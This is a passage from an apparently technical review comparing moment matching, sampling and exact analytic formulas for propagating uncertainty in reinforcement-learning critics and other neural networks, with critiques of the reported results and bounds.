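Moment matching learned a little faster and ended at the same level. On the mixed recordings, its average was higher when 1% of the data came from the better policy (37.0 to 32.4) but lower when half of it did (55.8 to 62.2). These averages do not support the claim by Akgül and colleagues that moment matching also had better final performance on those recordings.

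Akgül and colleagues say learning is faster because moment matching gives sharper estimates. In an illustration, the critic's values for 10,000 sampled next states were widely spread, while moment matching gave a similar mean with a much smaller variance. But the penalty is supposed to measure this spread, which should not shrink with more samples. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate the standard deviation of a Gaussian output to within 0.7%, so if moment matching gives a much smaller value, it is underestimating the uncertainty. This is probably because the method propagates only variances. Kuang and Lin list it among those that ignore covariances, the simplification that made the standard deviation ten times too small in the averaging network.

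The penalties were also too small in practice. Akgül and colleagues measured how often the penalty was at least as large as the error in the target. With moment matching, it was large enough in 16% to 74% of cases, depending on the task. That share was higher than for the sampling methods in 9 of the 12 tasks, but the average penalty was smaller than the error in all 12.

This weakens the theoretical argument, which assumes that the penalty covers the error. Under that assumption, Akgül and colleagues prove an upper limit for each method on how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best possible. The sampling limit shrinks as the number of samples grows, while the moment-matching limit does not depend on samples. They argue that the moment-matching limit is much tighter for realistic numbers of samples. In their running example, the total future reward cannot exceed about 1,170.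 With ten samples and 95% confidence, the sampling limit contains a factor of about 3,100, which is then multiplied by the size of the critic's weights and twice the length of an episode, so the limit excludes no possible shortfall. The moment-matching limit also contains these last two kinds of factor and may exclude none either. A looser upper limit does not prove that a method performs worse, and Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that they derived both limits themselves.

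Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, made a cleaner comparison, in which only the calculation of the average changed. Their estimate of future reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian-shaped bumps. The average of a bump over a Gaussian next state has an exact formula. In one dimension, for a bump of height 1, width $\ell$ and centre $c$, and a next state with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

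$$\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+\sigma^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-c)^2}{2(\ell^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

Suppose the bump is narrow, with $\ell = 0.1$, and the next state is centred on it with $\sigma = 0.3$. The exact average is 0.32. Using only the predicted mean gives 1, about three times the exact value. An estimate from four samples is correct on average but has a typical error of 0.18, which falls to 0.09 with 16 samples. Errors this large can easily make a worse action look better.

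Sharma and Precup trained programs to swing up a simulated pendulum while adding Gaussian noise to the observations. Over ten training runs per method, the exact formula gave the fastest learning and the highest reward. Sampling with 16 draws did better than sampling with 4 but much worse than the exact formula, and using only the mean did substantially worse. The differences grew when the noise doubled.

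The experiment shows that very small samples can harm learning. Sampling would converge to the same average with more draws, so its disadvantage should disappear, but Sharma and Precup tested at most 16. Their exact formula depends on the special form of the reward estimate. The number of bumps needed grows quickly with the number of state variables, which limits the method to small problems unless it can work on a compressed description of the state.

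This test also does not propagate a sensor's stated precision through a network. The program treats each noisy observation as exact and learns from the data how widely the next one varies. About 68% of the observations fell within one predicted standard deviation, as they should, but a variance head can achieve this without any information about the sensor.

### Comparisons on real measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared propagation with input sampling on a working vehicle or robot with real sensor noise. The closest is Thompson and McCrory's battery test, which used real electrical measurements and uncertainties caused by temperature changes. It included 165 measurements, 124 of them for training.

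The test confirmed Thompson and McCrory's exact formulas but did not compare practical methods, and they left the question of how much computation the methods need to future work. They also did not check whether the calculated uncertainty matched the errors in predicted battery health. Earlier researchers had produced the input uncertainties by Monte Carlo sampling, which carried the temperature effects through a model of the battery's circuit.

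*Polarized Target Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Measurements with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses sampling on its own. Its network removes noise from a spectrum, the curve from which physicists calculate how strongly the atomic nuclei in a target are aligned. The researchers make noisy copies of the spectrum by sampling the instrument's measured noise, then run the fixed network on each copy. They can pass every cleaned curve through the next stage of the analysis, so the same samples give the uncertainty of the final result. Propagation would need a suitable formula or derivative for each stage and would have to keep the covariances between neighbouring points on the curve.
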